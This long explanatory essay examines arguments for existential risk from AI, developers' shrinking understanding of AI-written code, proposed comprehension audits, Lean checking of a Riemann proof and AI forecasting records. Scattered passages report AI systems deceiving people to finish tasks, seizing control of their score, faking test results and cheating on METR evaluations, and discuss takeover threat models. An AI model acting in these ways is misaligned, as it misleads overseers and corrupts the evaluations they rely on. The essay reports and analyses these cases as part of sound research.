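A reader can follow some of the argument without studying AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who introduced the lectures, said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things. Most readers can see this because they know that clever people can have terrible aims. They can also see why a much more capable opponent with conflicting goals is dangerous.

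Even here, a general principle may not settle the case. AI Impacts, a research group, published a list of arguments for existential risk from AI and replies to them. One reply is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not clearly dominate them. Another is that companies are more capable than any individual, so someone who expects capable AI to take over should explain why companies have not. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that companies are made up of people and that the gap between a superintelligence and people would be far larger. Anyone can weigh these points, but careful people may weigh them differently.

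What training instils in a model is an empirical question, mainly for machine learning. Kraus doubts the comparison between training and evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution to test its products and make changes. The cases Christiano described show that training can produce systems that deceive people to finish a task, but not that a stronger system would have lasting goals of its own. As thezvi notes, an AI might seize control of its score and then not care about controlling anything else.

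Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on weak AI cannot show what a strong AI would do, because people can safely test only AI that cannot kill them. Relying on such tests is like testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus points out that this argument assumes a sharp division between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. If abilities grow gradually, each generation could help make the next one safe.

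Whether warnings would come first and whether anyone could use them are engineering questions. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the Titan, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. Its makers fitted sensors to the hull to detect trouble early. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the readings showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company had no theory of what this meant, and nobody there treated it as an emergency. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause, and six of the seven missions they later sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

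They say people aren't ready to use clear warnings, but they don't claim to know whether any will come. The incidents of 2026 were warnings by any ordinary standard, and they came from systems people could still stop, which fits Kraus's expectation of visible trouble along the way. Kraus also thought it implausible that an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, like Sable, would arrive in a world with no serious safety testing. Government testers were already at work when Claude's proof came, so the story was wrong on that point, though their tests might not catch a system like Sable.

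How governments would respond is a question for historians and political scientists. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the example of COVID-19. Scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but as of August 2025 governments had not ended research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a smaller AI disaster could set off a harsh response if officials had prepared one. Kraus replies that their claim that humanity handles shocks badly would need its own book.

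The number of claims also matters, because the conclusion depends on all five. If a person is equally confident in each claim, given that the earlier ones are true, multiplying the five probabilities gives the chance that all of them are true. The person can then work backwards from the overall confidence they want to find how confident they must be in each claim.

| Overall chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed in each of the five claims |
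|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 40% |

The top figure is the chance of being killed by AI that Yudkowsky once gave a *New York Times* columnist. It requires near certainty about training and about a war that nobody has fought, and one person can hardly become that certain by reading the arguments. But someone who finds each claim only a little more likely than not still gets about 5%. The 5% excludes catastrophes that happen in other ways.

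### If it is simple, why do experts disagree?

If one careful person could check the argument, experts who have heard it would probably agree. But Hinton puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, dismisses the danger. Some AI experts know little about safety research, which may partly explain the disagreement.

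Yudkowsky and Soares think that disagreement is a sign of an immature field, which they compare to alchemy. They say roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global nuclear war risked a global catastrophe. They argue that immaturity is reassuring in most fields, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built a bomb. But they think companies can grow powerful AI systems without understanding them.

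Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is plausible, but it supports their conclusion less than it may seem to, and they grant that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis. The nuclear comparison is also uneven, because the scientists are imagined agreeing that a weapon would do what its makers built it to do, while the dispute about AI is over whether it will do something else. And if the field is like alchemy, people who predict disaster also lack a mature theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an alchemist who doesn't know which substances are poisonous should stop tasting them. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that their prediction of disaster is right.

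### Enough for caution, perhaps not for a remedy

Bengio takes a position between these two. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people behaves as its makers intend. With stakes this high, he says, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable, so researchers should try several approaches. By the table above, a person who thinks each of the five claims is more likely false than true can still reach 1%.

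People who take the danger seriously still recommend different remedies, and choosing among them takes more knowledge than recognizing the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Bengio favours research, regulation and treaties. Christiano wants companies to slow down, but worries that thieves could steal a powerful model while its makers held it back. Whether a pause helps depends partly on how well companies guard their computers, which can't be worked out from arguments about an AI's goals.

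Yudkowsky and Soares say that people cannot tell which proposed methods for controlling a superintelligence would work. That seems to conflict with asking readers to judge the case for themselves. They answer that an outsider can at least see that the plans are vague. This test is reasonable but weak, because a plan that looks vague in a public summary may be detailed in the laboratory. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is more cautious. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarises, he says that the companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

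The objection to Bengio's position is that every specific form of caution has drawbacks. Bengio accepts that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer later. A person who knows only that the danger is real cannot say how much delay is worth accepting.

If many people from unrelated fields read the book and its best critics, and their estimates of the danger moved closer together, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the short argument is enough. If estimates kept swinging with technical results that outsiders cannot assess, specialists would have to make the judgement. So far there are mostly single cases, such as *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, whose writer became more worried but was definitely not convinced.

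Evidence about the danger itself would have to come from the models. If researchers traced a model's cheating to its cause, as NASA did with the Apollo fire, and their repair still worked in much more capable models, the claim that training gives AI the wrong goals would look much weaker. If repairs kept failing as models became more capable, the claim would look stronger, and people would have less time to act on it.

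## Do the people who build AI systems understand them?

To trace a model's cheating to its cause, somebody has to understand the model, and its makers have the best chance. They know the training procedure well, but they understand less about why it works and little about how the finished model works inside. They used to know the code and experiments behind the model best, because they did that work themselves, but AI now does much of it.

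### The training process

The central step of training is simple enough for a textbook. A language model reads some text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually follows. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. The computer uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In later stages, developers reward the model for good answers and finished tasks, and the computer adjusts the weights in much the same way.

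Developers know exactly what the computer does during training, but not always why one method works better than another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress in the field as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas that change the whole approach arrive years apart. Farmers bred better wheat in a similar way for centuries before anyone knew about genes. They learned which crosses to make, but couldn't have listed everything else that had changed in the plant.

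The error also measures only how well the model predicts text. It doesn't show whether the model has learned to write computer viruses or to flatter people, so developers have to test for such things afterwards.

### Inside the finished model

A company can read every weight in its own model and could, in principle, repeat by hand all the arithmetic behind an answer. But the weights aren't labeled with what they do, and no programmer chose them.

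Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's calculations do. One method uses a second, simpler network to split the model's activity into patterns that people can recognise, such as one that appears whenever the text is about a particular city. Researchers trace how one pattern sets off another, then suppress a pattern and see whether the answer changes as they expected. In 2025 a team at Anthropic used this method to show that a Claude model writing a rhyming couplet had picked the rhyming word before it began the second line. When the team suppressed the pattern for that word, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word.

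That is real understanding, in the sense that it lets people work out what would happen if conditions changed. But it covered one answer at a time, and the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even a short prompt took hours of work. To judge whether a model is dangerous, people need to know what it would do in situations nobody has examined, and they can't learn that from a collection of explained answers.

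### The code and the experiments

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic, the share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. But quantity matters for understanding, because an engineer who spends as long as before reading code can give each line only an eighth of the attention.

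Some engineers at AI companies have stopped reading most of the code they work with. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and nobody has published a count of how many staff work this way.

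People are also designing fewer of the experiments themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents had worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a researcher who had designed none of the experiments would have difficulty explaining why.

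Not understanding code written by an AI agent is riskier than not understanding the output of a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into a computer's basic instructions. Programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago, when compilers became good enough to trust, and hardly anyone regards that as a dangerous loss of understanding. But a compiler follows fixed rules, while an AI agent has to guess what the engineer wanted, and agents have left work half done and faked test results. Bodkin and colleagues add that mistakes in research code can end up in the next model, where they may be impossible to detect and can require the company to retrain it.

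Reading every line would not catch everything either. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change at Anthropic. When the company ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on its website.

### What AI help does to a programmer's understanding

People who no longer write code can still supervise it if they understand it well enough to notice mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who work with AI gain that understanding. They recruited 52 programmers who had used the programming language Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, each person had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio.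 The first printed a message every second while other tasks ran, and the second fetched records and handled cases where some were missing.

Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write both programs correctly. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took, without AI, a 14-question quiz on Trio that covered finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the package.

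The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in a hundred such experiments. The biggest difference was on questions about finding bugs, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

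Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of nearly everyone and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
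| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the assistant to learn did about as well as those without it, or better. That is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who ask good questions might have scored well anyway.

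One likely reason for the gap is that programmers without AI hit more errors, typically three against one in the AI group, and had to work out what each meant. Some people in the AI group said afterwards that they had felt lazy and wished they had paid more attention. In an early trial, about 35% of participants used AI when they weren't supposed to, and clearer instructions only brought this down to about 25%.

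The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people on something new to them, so it can't show what happens to experts over several years. The assistant was also much weaker than today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents leave people with less to do.

### Asking the team to explain its work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which developers must explain their own work to independent auditors before the work may continue. Each audit examines a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, including the parts done by AI.

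1. Auditors with expert technical skills spend months inside the company, learning its systems and following its work.
2. They choose which contributions to audit, some at random and others because people seem to be reviewing the work less carefully.
3. They study a contribution without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like the oral examination for a doctorate, the contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
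5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what people understood when they approved the work. The contributors can appeal to a review board.

The contributors must deeply understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed. They also need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results. For the model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, they need only the limited understanding that is normal in the industry.

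Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the standard with two invented cases. In the first, a team's software runs many experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says the software ignores runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, they find that the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails. In the second case, an engineer never found the cause of a strange test result but can list the likely causes and explain the decision to move on. That team passes, even though the engineer's reasoning was flawed, because the auditors are testing understanding, not judgement.

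After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problems. An executive becomes responsible for meeting a deadline. If failures are repeated or affect critical systems, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. A team that doesn't hold the meeting on time faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until it holds the meeting.

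Bodkin and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for a whole contribution that many people made together. Instead, at least one person in the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, and different people can answer different questions. The arrangement is the same as in Hardwig's group of physicists, except that an outsider checks that somebody understands every part of the evidence. Such a team can still miss a problem that arises between two people's parts, as in the handovers between specialists. The auditors ask how the components work together, but 90 minutes is a short time to examine a system that took months to build.

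A limited number of random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding but not a rare one. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. This is why Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to follow warning signs as well.

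### Thinner review in open-source projects

One possible warning sign would be people reviewing each other's code less closely. Companies don't publish data on this, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They measured the share of accepted changes that someone other than the author had reviewed, and the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines of code. They separately counted accounts that had submitted at least 300 accepted changes in a quarter, usually with automated tools.

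| | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with no detected AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Changes with detected AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Changes from very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still review most changes from ordinary accounts, but they write less than half as many comments per line as before. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Comments per line would fall even if reviewers worked just as hard, because there is more code to review, and fewer comments could also mean better code. But a reviewer with nearly three times as much to read will probably understand less of each piece.

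The evidence that reviews fell for high-volume accounts is weaker than it looks. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of those accounts' changes in June 2026. The lower review rate for AI-written changes also disappears when larger teams get more weight in the average. By the end of the study, the researchers detected AI in only about 17% of changes, but many programmers use it without leaving a trace, so some of the "no detected AI" code was surely AI-written too. These findings don't show what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI, whose staff work under different pressures.

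### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues consider the objection that every developer would fail their proposed audits, because nobody can explain how today's models work. They reply that developers are excused from explaining this. That makes the audits possible, but it also means a company could pass every one and still not know what its model will do.

Auditors might also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that the company not choose its auditor. Auditors might lack the skill to tell a fluent answer from understanding, or staff might cram or secretly use AI. Short notice and follow-up questions should help with that, though a company under pressure to release a product would have a strong reason to coach its staff.

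The audits could turn engineers into scapegoats for systems they can't control. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the whole team shares responsibility and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. This may be hard to maintain, since people will remember which team delayed a release. Competition could also lead companies to weaken the audits, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to require them.

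Another objection is that AI could review AI's work, so people wouldn't need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has shown that this is adequate. Anthropic's figures support AI review as an extra check, but a reviewer that misses two-thirds of known bugs can't replace people who understand the system.

The main weakness is that no one has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If one contribution in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they found none, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to show otherwise.

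### A correct proof that its author cannot fully explain

Levent Alpöge would probably fail a test of how well he understands his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

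Yet other mathematicians have good reason to believe the proof, because they didn't have to rely on Alpöge's understanding, or on Claude's. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement by the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, which sets out four checks:

- Experts had reviewed the statement of the hypothesis in the library.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors and got the same result.
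- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and not a similar one.
- Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted every step.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) shows that the statement was in the library before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a computer with no network connection matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the original.

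Using several checkers matters because any one of them can have a bug. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have themselves been proven never to accept a false proof.

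Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician pointed to a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, according to Understanding AI. Other mathematicians are still working through it. Masullo presumably understands his argument, but nobody can yet be sure it is correct.

Alpöge's proof still lacks what Terence Tao calls the "penumbra", the know-how that surrounds a proof, such as which ideas failed and which steps matter, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. That know-how can come later. In October OpenAI released a long AI-written proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had summarised the argument in half a page. In an older example, a team used Lean to check and simplify a proof by Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician,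 without fully understanding it, according to Lean (2026).

### What it would take to certify an AI system

Software can check a proof like this because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says and on the axioms, and because each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. People need to understand the statement but not the proof. If software could check a proof that an AI system is safe, it would matter much less that nobody understands the inside of the model.

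To prove that a model is safe, somebody would first have to define "safe" exactly. A model is a mathematical function, so one could try to prove a statement such as "for every possible input, the output has property S". Some properties are easy to define, such as "the output is shorter than 1,000 words". But "the output does not help anyone to make a biological weapon" depends on what readers already know and which recipes would work, and nobody has a mathematical definition of either. A definition with a gap would be dangerous because a model could satisfy it without being safe, much as models already cheat to get high scores.

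The proof would also need assumptions about the world outside the model, and unlike the axioms of mathematics, these can be wrong because of a practical mistake. If someone had proved a result about the UK AI Security Institute's December hacking test, the proof would have applied to a different network from the one used, because of the setup error.

Somebody would then have to find the proof. Nobody could try every input, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts that are 100 fragments long. Researchers would have to reason about the weights instead, which they have managed for small networks and narrow properties. AI might eventually do this for large models, and it wouldn't matter if the proof were as unreadable as Alpöge's, as long as people understood the statement being proved and trusted the checkers. The proof would still apply only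 to one version of one model, so the company would need a new one whenever it changed the weights.

Until then, people have to rely on tests, which give weaker assurance. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After three million tests without a failure, that limit is one in a million, but a model that answers a billion questions a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that real questions resemble the test questions, and someone who wants to misuse the model will look for questions that don't.

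## How well have experts predicted the progress of AI?

Tests can show what a finished model does, but preparing for the dangers of later models also requires forecasts of roughly what they will be able to do and when. Psychologists had studied expert forecasts for decades before anyone asked experts to forecast AI progress.

Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about twenty years from the mid-1980s, from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance, and worse than a formula that assumed recent trends would continue. Some people do much better. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters.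 Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Scoring a forecast

Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens is not necessarily wrong, so researchers score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

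Under this formula, forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

A forecasting score means little on its own because it depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can score almost perfectly by predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The fairest comparison is between forecasts that people or simple rules made on the same questions at the same time.

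### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Four of those questions were about AI's results on hard tests. Three asked how AI would score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

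| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' probabilities have an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the domain experts' about 0.58 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

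The domain experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but perhaps not because they knew more about AI. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

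Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

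Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant ahead of roughly five in six of the others. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. Two decades earlier, Tetlock's political experts had done worse than a simple trend extrapolation.

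### The 2025 survey

People who follow AI closely did better when forecasting only a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, so most had a strong interest in the subject. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

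The first part of the survey asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on five tests.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
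| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if it started from the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 model reached around the time of the survey. So the no-change rule, which beat most people in the tournament, would have done badly on these tests.

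The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons and found that some had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would not publicize high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Respondents had more trouble with questions about the world outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's outdated starting point explains only part of the error. It was $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Starting from the true figure, even respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also overestimated public worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances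 as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Under OpenAI's rule, a model qualified as "high" if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known kind. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and they were probably right, but meeting the second condition was enough. An event with a 30% chance should happen nearly a third of the time, so this one result is weak evidence of poor judgement. However, Epoch AI adds that a separate study found superforecasters and biologists making the same mistake.

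Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Someone who correctly predicts next year's test scores can still disagree with others about what those scores mean.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, where length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. A model with an "80% time horizon" of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself needs.

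The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters who answer questions about AI every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model at four hours, which would exceed all three forecasts.

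Extrapolating a simple trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That estimate is for tasks a model completes half the time, so it is only a rough guide to the 80% measure. Extending that trend from the panel's starting point gives about 11 hours by the end of December. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling every seven months.

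The panel also forecast when a model would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. On METR's trend, a model would have reached that level in late November 2026.

It is unclear whether it did happen, because the measurement has become so difficult. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, it estimated a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, but the true figure was probably somewhere between 5 and 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

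Cheating makes models' abilities even harder to measure. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it sometimes cheated. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it ignored the attempts with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

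Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at 4 minutes in March 2023 and its o1 model was at 40 minutes in December 2024, so models covered most of the easy range between those dates. A trend line that includes that period will be too steep.

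### When forecasts run too fast

Naam thinks many recent forecasts have been too high, at least for everyday work. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities to estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But when researchers at Google and OpenAI give AI systems real tasks, the systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the benchmark trend overstates these figures 41-fold and 33-fold respectively, and that *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, overstates them more than 100-fold.

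Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, whereas real tasks often have neither. If OpenAI's researchers gave their agents vague or impossible tasks, the measured success rate would be too low. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an adjustment for this.

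By another measure, the *AI 2027* scenario looks too slow. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes this as several months ahead of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR thinks that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

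So the same scenario overestimated the length of real tasks at Google and OpenAI and underestimated the speed of research at Anthropic. Whether AI progress has been faster or slower than expected depends on which measure the forecaster was asked to predict.

The panel's longer-term forecasts can't be checked yet. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defines this as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If most members do come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

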